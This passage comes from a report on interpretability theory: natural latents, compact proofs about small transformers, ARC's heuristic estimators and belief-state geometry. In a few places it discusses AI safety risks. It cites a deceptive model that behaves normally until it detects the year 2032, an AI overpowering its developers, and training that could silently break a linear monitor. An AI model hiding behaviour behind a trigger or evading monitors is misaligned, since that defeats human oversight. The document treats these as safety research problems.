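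The main theorem is that if X₁ and X₂ are independent given one variable, and a second variable can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂ alone, then the first variable determines the second. This is because the first variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and anything that can be recovered from each of them alone is shared. In the coin example, the bias determines which side comes up more often, except when the coin is very close to fair.

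Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but their models may contain different variables. If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's makes X₁ and X₂ independent, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. If both are natural latents, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names. In alignment, Alice could be a person and Bob an AI.

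Wentworth and Lorell also prove that weaker conditions are not enough. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, since either makes the two parts independent. To guarantee a result for every choice Bob could make, Alice needs a variable that is recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the second condition. The results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Another researcher's post, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, gives a different proof of the main theorem.

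Theory-first researchers ask for this kind of result. It gives a reason why two minds should share a concept, regardless of how either mind works. Wentworth can object to researchers choosing units and still propose his own definition, because he can prove that it has a property people need.

However, natural latents do not always exist, and in practice the interesting ones are approximate. Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, so part of the ontology is assumed. The theorem proves that Bob's variable determines Alice's, but it does not show how to find Bob's variable in billions of weights or how hard the translation would be to compute.

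### The missing link to networks

Wentworth hopes his "grand theorem" will connect this mathematics to trained networks by showing which structures in a network, and which in a human brain, tend to match the same natural abstractions. He also imagines an instrument called a "pragmascope". Its users would train a network on some part of the world, find the structures the theorem specifies, and use them to identify the natural concepts in that part of the world.

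*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's latest yearly account, divides the remaining work in two. In the "territory-first" half, researchers study the world to find out which summaries suit it. Natural latents belong to this half, but they leave many questions unanswered. They may show that temperature should appear in the laws of a gas without showing what those laws are. They also specify what information a good description must contain, but not what form it should take.

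The "mind-first" half, which studies how a network comes to represent the patterns in its data, matters most for interpretability but has the least theory. Wentworth says it is much more open than the other half. He thinks singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, is probably a necessary tool, but none of the existing pieces reaches the core of the problem. He and Lorell had moved on from natural latents by 2025 and were looking for their next research direction.

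The evidence that concepts converge is mostly indirect. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests the babies had already picked out what the word refers to, and that researchers have successfully merged parts of separately trained networks. This evidence is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because networks could share concepts that autoencoders fail to find consistently. But it doesn't show that the shared concepts are natural latents.

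Around the start of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to apply their theory to an image generator. They worked on an editor that was supposed to change natural latents inside the network, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. It didn't work very well. They had deliberately tried the quickest approach at every step, so the failure is weak evidence against the theory, and Wentworth said they learned little from it. He had earlier got similar results on a small network trained on handwritten digits, but counted those as a success because he was aiming lower.

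They chose image generators because they care about patterns in the physical world. Wentworth thinks text is a poor place to start, since people have already turned the world into concepts before they write anything down. He calls interpretability's focus on language models a mistake. Others have answered that internet text is also closely tied to the structure of the world, so networks should follow much the same general rules when learning from text as from images. If Wentworth is right, most of the evidence from Claude and Llama bears only indirectly on his theory.

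### Criticism from Soares and other readers

Soares, who developed a similar idea at MIRI, shares the hope behind this work, and he reviewed Wentworth's earlier mathematics at length. One theorem was supposed to explain why minds would share concepts such as "window". Soares found that it worked only for an infinite number of variables and gave him no information about finite cases, such as the finite number of windows that exist. A second theorem showed that if a small summary of the relevant data exists, the probabilities must take a certain form. Soares thought this assumed that such summaries exist, when the hard part is explaining why they exist so often and how to find them. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap.

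Natural latents largely answer the first complaint, because the theorems cover finite, approximate cases. The second still applies, because the theorems assume that a natural latent exists and don't show how often one does for the untidy concepts that people care about. Wentworth and Lorell have also had trouble proving a related result, that an approximate natural latent containing some randomness can be replaced by one without any. The proof relied on an earlier result that turned out to be false, and they worked on a repair in public.

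Soares also expects less from a finished theory. He guesses that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and a mind's design, training and goals will strongly affect which ones it uses. If so, researchers could know every natural abstraction in an environment and still have to search a particular network to find which ones it had learned.

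Several commenters on the 2025 update think Wentworth is generalising too early. One compares him to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. This commenter says natural latents group together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". They think it would be better to study many individual words first. Another doubts that there is a single definition to find, and compares asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for "the formula for a strong economy".

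These critics have a point about the order of work. Alon's group catalogued a real network before it explained why the patterns were there, while natural latents come mainly from mathematics and a few well-understood physical systems. But the autoencoder studies show that collecting examples has problems too. Researchers have catalogued millions of features, and a large share of them may depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder.

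Finding the right concepts may not be enough. Wentworth wants to find a good target among an AI's concepts and point the AI's planning at it. Some commenters argue that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI may have no natural counterpart for them. One also argues that goals are spread messily across a mind, so no small edit could replace them. Another replies that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, which suggests that a general planner accepts goals as a separate input. If goals are in fact spread across the network, a goal may not correspond to any single unit, however well researchers choose their units.

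## Compact proofs and formal measures of explanation

Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network, and the usual tests gave no way to choose between them. A score for how much each one explains would help. One proposal is to measure how much an explanation helps someone prove about the network. The Alignment Research Center proposes measuring how well an explanation lets a computer predict the network's average behaviour without relying on test runs.

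### Proving accuracy without checking every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. But the proof is very long even for four numbers, which was the most the team could manage, and each extra number makes it at least 64 times longer.

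They took one network apart and found a simple mechanism. Its single attention head forms a weighted average of information from the four numbers, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it would. The head then copies whatever it attends to. If the inputs are 7, 23, 22 and 5, the weights are roughly:

23: 1/(1 + 1/3.44) ≈ 0.77

22: (1/3.44)/(1 + 1/3.44) ≈ 0.23

7 and 5: almost 0

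So 23 gets the highest score, and the network outputs it.

This structure makes a much shorter proof possible. Because the head takes a weighted average, its output for four different numbers lies between its outputs for simpler inputs. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on the complicated one. The simple inputs contain only the largest number, the last number (where the network gives its answer) and at most one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose those three numbers. Their order hardly affects the network's output, so the researchers could assume the least favourable order each time.

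The team wrote 102 proof strategies and ran each on 151 networks that differed only in their random seed. This table shows four of the strategies, with the guarantees averaged over the networks.

| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups small numbers together and assumes the worst of them | 2 million | 70.2% |
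| Also uses cheap approximations for two parts of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee falls quickly as proofs get shorter still.

The explanation came from one network, but the 95.3% guarantee typically varied by less than one percentage point across all 151 networks. The team also tested the method on 604 networks that read a different number of inputs. This is a modest success on the generality test, but better than sparse autoencoders have done, since many of their features change with the random seed.

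### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

To prove a guarantee, researchers have to assume the worst about everything they leave out. In these networks, the parts they left out were tiny. The main pattern in the attention, which gives more weight to larger numbers, was about 620 times as strong as the next one. When the team removed the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

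But the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 10,000 leftover effects each push an answer's score up or down by 0.01:

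if they all push the same way: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

if their directions are unrelated: about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1

If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost certainly get it right, but proving this requires a reason why the errors don't all add up in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable reason. Errors can build up over more layers in larger models, so the lack of such a reason may be the main obstacle to using the method on them.

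The guarantee partly measures the quality of the explanation. Among proofs of the same type, networks that fitted the simple description of attention more closely got better guarantees. The relationship was moderate. Where it was clearest, for one type of proof, fit accounted for 41% of the variation. The guarantee also depends on how skilful the proof is, so a poor guarantee can come from a clumsy proof as well as a bad explanation. Leaving out one algebraic trick cut the 70.2% in the table to 34.9%, for the same networks and at about the same proof length.

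*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, and cites two later papers that use them. One, by Wu, Jaburi and others, studies card shuffles. Its networks contain neurons, unlike the largest-of-four networks, but have only 14,400 possible inputs (120 × 120). The largest-of-four networks have 8,320 weights each, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model that got 9.11 wrong, has about a million times as many.

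There is also a much easier way to find out how accurate a network is. Somebody who runs a largest-of-four network on 1,000 random inputs will usually estimate its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points:

√(0.9992 × 0.0008/1,000) ≈ 0.0009

This estimate is not a proof, because the sample could be unrepresentative, but it is far closer to the truth than 95.3%. If an explanation gives a less accurate estimate than a thousand random tests, we can reasonably ask how much it explains. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has since centred its research on that question.

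### Independent until somebody finds a reason

Gross and colleagues suggested one way around the worst-case problem: settling for what typically happens. This is the idea behind heuristic arguments, which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in 2022. You presume that quantities are independent unless you know a specific reason they aren't. This gives you a best estimate with no guarantee, which you revise if somebody finds such a reason.

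Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example. Imagine a detector that labels an AI's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and suppose each of them holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

To measure that by testing random inputs, you would need about 10¹⁸ of them. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. Now suppose somebody discovers that the third condition holds half the time when the first two do. The estimate becomes:

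10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻¹³

The risk is 500,000 times higher than the first estimate, which was reasonable given what anyone knew but would have been badly wrong as a guarantee.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of the centre's researchers, acknowledges that an estimate built on such assumptions could perform terribly. Its author argues that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a better argument that would explain the failure and correct the estimate. This conjecture is a version of what the centre calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if something happens that is very unlikely according to a simple argument, there must be a structural reason.

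The centre also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning that they follow from the network's structure and never assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Someone extrapolating from that sample would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would count those 100 outputs as 1 but keep using 0 for all other inputs until there was an explanation of why their outputs should be different.

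That looks perverse, but it fits Yudkowsky's argument that an AI's good behaviour in safe tests is a bad guide to what it will do elsewhere. However, the standard is not yet fully formal. The centre says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and its researchers judge for themselves which methods qualify.

The centre's main conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network's own list of weights, that would let a mechanistic estimator predict its average output as accurately as random sampling does at the same computing cost. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random runs typically give an error of:

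√(0.95 × 0.05/10,000) ≈ 0.002

So an estimator with the same computing budget has to get within about 0.2 percentage points.

An explanation could work just by containing the answer. The Alignment Research Center prevents this by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for it to list all the answers.

### Estimates for untrained networks

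In May 2026, the centre's researchers published a method that beats sampling for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers untrained networks made only of layers of neurons, with random weights.

A single neuron shows how somebody can work out an average from the weights alone. Take the earlier neuron with weights 3 and −2. If its two inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the total also follows a bell curve, with variance 3² + (−2)² = 13. With negative totals replaced by zero, the average output is:

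√13/√(2π) ≈ 3.61 × 0.399 ≈ 1.44

An average over 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.21.

Later layers are harder, because the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve and are related to one another. The researchers therefore pass a summary from layer to layer. It includes each neuron's average and how pairs of neurons vary together, and can also include similar quantities for three or four neurons at a time. A longer summary takes more compute but is more accurate if the network is wide enough.

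In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had about 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower when there were four, using the same amount of compute. With eight hidden layers, the versions with the longest summaries did worse than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed depth, their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. The proof covers a somewhat simpler family of neurons than their experiments used.

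The method was especially good at estimating rare events. With computation equivalent to 5,695 random runs, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Nearly every random sample of 5,695 runs would contain no such event.

These results do not yet apply to networks that can do anything useful. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think this may be because their guarantees hold only for random weights. The centre has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates, with a prize pool of at least $100,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the centre, says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it calls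 "remarkably hard".

A network with random weights has no skill to explain, but it can serve as Alon's null model. If researchers can predict its behavior, they can tell when a trained network behaves differently and needs further explanation.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center has had much less success with trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The centre's researchers have worked longest on those that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest.

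The researchers use "surprise accounting" to judge whether they fully understand a network. Each check an explanation relies on adds one bit to the total if it could equally well have gone either way. A coincidence with a 1 in 2¹¹ chance adds 11 bits. They then add the surprise that remains given the explanation. They claim full understanding if the total is no more than the bits of selection that training needed to find the network.

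The smallest network they describe has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, and they can derive that error rate from its weights. Their explanation costs:

the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1: 14 bits

which of two quantities is larger, in four cases: 4 bits

two quantities being almost equal, in two cases: 2 × 11 = 22 bits

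total: 40 bits

They think training plausibly needed about that much selection, so they count the network as fully understood. Just listing the ten weights at ordinary computer precision, 32 bits each, would take 320 bits. The score therefore penalises an explanation at too low a level, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares could only illustrate with a car's differential.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to roughly match the efficiency of sampling, and they believe they "more-or-less" understand the network.

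The team could not turn what they knew about one network into an estimate as good as sampling. The network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and picks out the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. They did find that some of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far with one particular number left out, which is useful because the second-largest number becomes the largest once you leave out the real largest. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that gets 99% right. But they had traced only five of the original network's neurons, most of the others had dense connections, and the small errors in their approximations grew as they went on.

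Many interpretability researchers would be pleased with this result. The team found neurons with clear roles, explained what those roles were for, and used the idea to write something better than the trained network. This partly meets Soares's demand for hand-written programs, although people already knew how to find the second-largest number in a list. The centre still calls its explanation incomplete. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) described matching sampling as a "practical intermediate target" on the way to complete understanding that can be surprisingly hard to reach even for these tiny models.

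The centre comes closer than other theory-first groups to saying in advance what it would accept. *AlgZoo* mentions earlier attempts to understand small networks fully, including work on modular addition and group operations, but concludes that the field is not close to fully understanding the networks in the collection. It adds that researchers will probably need to find models with a few hundred parameters easy to understand fully before they can do the same for large language models. By this standard, attribution graphs for Claude are very far from full understanding.

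Sampling is a strange benchmark for understanding, though, because it provides none. The five neurons that the team traced could help somebody predict the effect of cutting a particular connection, which random testing of the intact network would not. An explanation can help with many such questions and still give a poor estimate of overall accuracy. The score is most useful for checking claims that an explanation is complete, which have often turned out to be too strong.

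### What a score leaves out

Both kinds of score depend on the choice of inputs to average over. In the largest-of-four networks, the copying mechanism is reliable only for numbers above about 6. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs, about one in 7,000, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. A network could get all of these wrong with little effect on its average accuracy. Someone who used it only to compare small numbers could then find it useless, despite a valid proof that it is 95% accurate.

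This is the gap that matters most for the first critical try. A proof about how an AI behaves in the situations it usually meets would not rule out very different behaviour in the rare situation where it could overpower its developers.

The centre's reply is that an explanation can be reused when the inputs change, even though the score can't. Suppose the first of the three catastrophe conditions is one in a million during testing but one in ten after release. Anyone who knows the structure can recalculate:

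10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹³

The recalculation is right only if the conditions are still independent in the new situation. But someone who had only tested the model and seen no catastrophes would have nothing to recalculate. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then would show nothing wrong, but examining the model's internals might reveal the check for the date.

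For now this is mostly a hope. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the centre does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The inputs are also a problem, because no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. The centre is willing to learn about those inputs from samples, because nature has not been optimised to mislead anyone, whereas training may have shaped the model to look better than it is. That distinction seems sensible, but the centre has spent little time on this problem.

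A formal score could help researchers choose which units to divide a network into. If they divide it badly, they have to account for a lot of influence between the parts, which makes their proof longer or its guarantee weaker. The division chosen by Wentworth's manager, who put rocks and widgets in separate teams, would score poorly. The score would give researchers a reason other than convenience to prefer one division over another, although it would still depend partly on their skill at writing proofs.

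But a good accuracy score doesn't establish which part of a network represents honesty, or whether any part does. Before the centre can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, someone has to define "catastrophe" precisely enough for a computer. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of the centre's agenda. If Demski is right that confusion about such concepts is the bottleneck in AI safety, even a perfect estimator wouldn't remove it.

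### Explanations that nobody can read

The centre does not expect people to read its explanations. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use the explanation, written in a formal language, to calculate the estimate. *AlgZoo* calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it is "perhaps not" interpretability.

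Whether this still counts as understanding depends on what people are supposed to understand. Deconfusion, in Soares's sense, happens to a person, and a trillion lines of formal explanation would not deconfuse anybody. Maxwell's equations improved on Faraday's notes partly because people could hold them in their heads.

People could still understand what the estimator assumes, why it works, and which kinds of network it works for, just as an accountant can understand how a company's books produce a total without remembering every transaction. If the centre succeeds, its researchers would have general reasons that apply to a whole class of networks and predict new cases, which is most of what principled understanding requires. But for a particular network, they might know only the number the estimator produces, and not why the network behaves as it does.

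Another advantage of readable explanations is that people can check them. Mathematicians sometimes trust a proof too long to read because a simple program has verified every step. The centre's explanations would not offer even that, because its main version of the principle lets the estimator use an explanation without verifying it. The centre argues that a training process might try many networks and keep an extremely unlucky one. Only someone who had watched the training would know this had happened, because nothing short and checkable in the finished weights would show it.

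Cryptography provides a second reason to study training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, interpreting the finished network would not help. The centre therefore wants to build up the explanation while the network learns, recording each new structure as it appears. Most interpretability findings so far come from studying finished networks, which may mean starting too late if the centre is right about the worst case.

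Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he describes its work as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely to be right. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if training can produce a skill, a similar search can also produce an explanation of it. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

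## Belief-state geometry: a theory that predicted what a network would represent

The Alignment Research Center tries to predict how a network behaves on average without running it. Another group has tried to predict what a network will contain, including the shape its activations will form, before training it. For most of the findings so far, researchers instead measured something first and looked for a reason afterwards.

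The theory comes from computational mechanics, a field that grew out of studying how well chaotic systems can be predicted. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied it to transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. (The residual stream is the list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.) They predicted that a network trained to predict the output of a hidden process will represent the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the process's hidden states. Adam Shai and his coauthor Paul Riechers belong to Simplex, a research group whose aims closely fit the question of this report. Simplex (2025) describes its mission as developing "a principled science of the representations and emergent behaviors of AI systems".

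### What an ideal observer believes

Imagine a machine in a closed box that is always in one of two states, A or B, and prints a 0 or a 1 every second. In state A it prints a 1 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer sees only the symbols, knows these rules, and starts out thinking A and B equally likely. Suppose the first symbol is a 1:

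belief in A after the 1: (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

after allowing for a possible switch: 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

after another 1: (0.74 × 0.8)/(0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

If the second symbol is a 0 instead, her belief in A drops to about 0.42. If she sees the 0 first and then the 1, it is about 0.58, because recent symbols count for more. Even a long run of 1s never raises her belief above about 0.96, since the machine might have just switched.

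A process like this is a hidden Markov model, and the observer's probabilities are her belief state. Shai and colleagues write the update as a single formula, where b is the list of probabilities and T is a table for the symbol she has just seen:

new b = bT/(sum of the entries of bT)

Each entry of T is the probability of printing that symbol and then moving from one state to another. For the symbol 1, the entries are 0.72 for A to A, 0.08 for A to B, 0.02 for B to A and 0.18 for B to B. If b is 0.5 and 0.5, bT is 0.37 and 0.13. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.74 and 0.26, the same as before.

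With two states, every possible belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves every belief to a new point, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Three possible symbols produce three copies, each containing three smaller copies, and so on. For some processes, plotting the ideal observer's belief after every possible sequence therefore produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

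### The predicted fractal

Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C, because an ideal observer's beliefs about its hidden state form an intricate fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional final-layer activations where each input's position matched the ideal observer's beliefs. The activations formed the predicted fractal when projected onto that plane.

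Regression can find patterns that are not there, so the team ran several controls. They fitted the slice on 20% of the inputs and found a similar error on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs, pairing each input with the belief for a different one. The regression then put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal. Interpretability researchers often leave out this sort of null model. Finally, the team repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the network and found that the fractal formed gradually during training.

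A second experiment tested whether the network keeps information that it does not need for the next symbol. To see why it might, suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, and an observer doesn't know where in the pattern she started. If she sees 0 and then 1, the random digit must be next. If she sees 1 and then 0, that 0 is equally likely to be the random digit or the fixed 0. In both cases, the next symbol has a 50% chance of being a 1. For the symbol after that, the chance of a 1 is zero in the first case and 75% in the second. A network that treated the two cases as the same could still predict the next symbol equally well, but it would do worse on the one after it.

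The experiment used a process that prints two random digits and then their XOR. There are 36 possible beliefs about this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The beliefs appeared only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer. The theory allows for this because the last layer can drop a distinction that doesn't affect the next digit.

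### Would any good predictor look like this?

A sceptic can reply that the result was inevitable, because anything that predicts a process well must store whatever the past reveals about the future, and the belief state is just that information. Shai and colleagues themselves cite a theorem that implies this for recurrent networks, which carry a single internal state from one symbol to the next. The implication is less direct for transformers, but few people would be surprised to find the information somewhere inside them.

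The Mess3 fractal is also weaker evidence than it looks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear formula converts Mess3 beliefs into next-letter probabilities and back. A linear fit therefore can't show whether a network stores beliefs about the hidden state or just its forecast of the next letter. The XOR experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence, even though its plot is less striking.

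The best reply to the sceptic concerns the form of the information. In the two-state example, a network could store the observer's belief as a probability or as the logarithm of the odds:

| What the observer has seen | Probability of A | Logarithm of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | 2.43 |

The two columns contain the same information, but their values are spaced differently. The first step is about two and a half times as long as the second in probabilities but only about a third longer in log odds, so no linear formula can turn one spacing into the other. A predictor can therefore encode everything the ideal observer knows without reproducing the geometry of her beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite an example, a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

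This reply works, but it also shows a limit of the theory. If a perfect predictor can do without linear beliefs, optimal prediction alone cannot explain why trained networks have them. The reason must involve the architecture or the training process. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues began to examine the architecture's role in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that the intermediate layers of simple transformers form fractals related to the ideal one but different from it, and traced these to a constrained version of the observer's update. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space* also distinguishes information from form. It argues that the data determine which features a predictor needs, while the type of process that generated the data determines the features' geometry.

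### Ten dimensions instead of 242

The most demanding prediction so far is about processes made of several parts. Suppose five hidden processes run side by side, each with three dimensions of hidden state, and an observer sees one symbol for each combination of their outputs. She could track every combination of hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or keep a separate belief about each process, which takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. Keeping separate beliefs loses no information if the processes are independent once she has seen the symbol.

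In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) predicted that transformers would use the second method and keep the five beliefs at right angles. They trained networks on 432 symbols with nothing to indicate that each symbol combined five outputs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The ideal ten-dimensional representation needs 10 dimensions to reach 95%, and the 242-dimensional one needs 135. The five parts were nearly perpendicular. Networks with 480 activations per symbol, more than enough for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

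The team then made the simple method slightly wrong by replacing some of the symbols with random ones. The observer can't tell which symbols are noise, so her beliefs about the five processes become entangled. When 20% of the symbols were random, the networks still ended up close to ten dimensions, though they lost some accuracy. With more noise, they reached ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and only later expanded to recover the lost accuracy. Optimizing for accuracy alone would not explain why they used ten dimensions first.

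Wentworth's rule about discovered units applies to these experiments. The theory specified the units before anyone looked, one small subspace for each independent process, and gave a reason for expecting them. The theory also suggests why sparse autoencoders struggle. It places similar beliefs close together within a subspace, so cutting the subspace into separate directions would break up a single quantity. Natural latents are another attempt to specify units in advance, but they have not yet had a comparable success in a trained network. However, the team knew about the five processes because they had built them. They say researchers will need new tools to find such subspaces in a network when nobody knows what the parts are.

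### From toy processes to language

To check whether a large model holds the correct beliefs, researchers first have to know what those beliefs are. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) notes that nobody can calculate them for ordinary language. Researchers have tried different workarounds, and each gives up some realism.

Balcells and colleagues gave six large open models, including a version of the Llama model that got 9.11 wrong, artificial text such as "F Q V F Q". Forty different hidden processes produced the sequences, each 20,000 letters long, and the models had not been trained on them. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear fit could recover the ideal observer's beliefs from the activations, with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, the activations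 contained information about beliefs that next-letter probabilities could not account for.

The team also replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one, and the model's predictions moved to what the new belief implied. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. But beliefs include next-letter probabilities, so intervening on one changes the other, and the team could not establish that the extra information in the beliefs affects later predictions. They had also picked processes that the models could predict well. The fits were surprisingly good even on sequences with no long-range structure, so some of the high R² comes from how easily a linear fit can find a small target in thousands of activations.

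*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) took the reverse approach, using natural-looking text but a small model. A language model writes ordinary documents while one of eight unrelated features influences its choice of words. The active feature changes about every 20 words or word pieces, and only to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A network with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, tracked which feature was active with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text where the features changed in random order, scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score does not depend on having learned the ring.

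The better evidence is that the first network arranged the eight features in a ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each feature and saw a circle, then realised that a lingering trace of the previous feature would produce one anyway, because the previous feature is always a neighbour. Jerpelea removed that effect by using only the words before the first change, and the circle disappeared from the plot. A more sensitive search still found the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight features in a ring, the true order fitted the activations best, and it did not stand out in either control network. The pattern accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages.

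Only one of these studies looks for beliefs in a large model reading real text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped the autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups whose joint activity filled a triangle or a four-cornered equivalent. To check that a group tracked a single belief, Levinson tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five groups passed in at least one of two versions of the test. None of three randomly assembled groups passed, but there would be a 23% chance of that, (8/13)³, even if random groups passed as often as real ones.

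One group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, and steering the model also worked better with this group than with any other. But the group passed only near the corners of its triangle, where the model is nearly certain, and failed in the middle, where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and that seems right. The theory has good support in large models on artificial sequences and some support in a small model on altered text, but it is still mostly a conjecture for ordinary language in a large model.

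### Beliefs without goals

This work is more general than any other finding about trained networks. The theory predicts an exact shape for any hidden process someone can write down, and the predictions came before the measurements. The work is much weaker on completeness. Shai and colleagues found the beliefs but did not identify a circuit that updates them, and later work on intermediate layers covers only simple cases.

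Training that rewards accurate prediction will keep the information in the belief state, because a network that discarded it would predict worse. Wentworth asks for this sort of reason, and it is missing for a feature that merely happens to be active when a model lies. But the hand-built XOR network has the information without the linear form. Further training could therefore break a monitor that reads beliefs with a linear fit, and the failure could go unnoticed because the network's prediction accuracy wouldn't drop.

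Theory-first researchers should find belief-state geometry more relevant to agency than modular addition. Wentworth lists world models among the components of agency, and the concept of a belief state defines precisely what it means for a system to track a world it cannot see directly. It may also help with Soares's puzzle about why a hunter-gatherer's thoughts represent reality when a chessboard does not, although nobody has made that argument in detail. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning researchers arrived at much the same definition when they studied agents that must act without seeing everything, and it extends the geometry to agents that interact.

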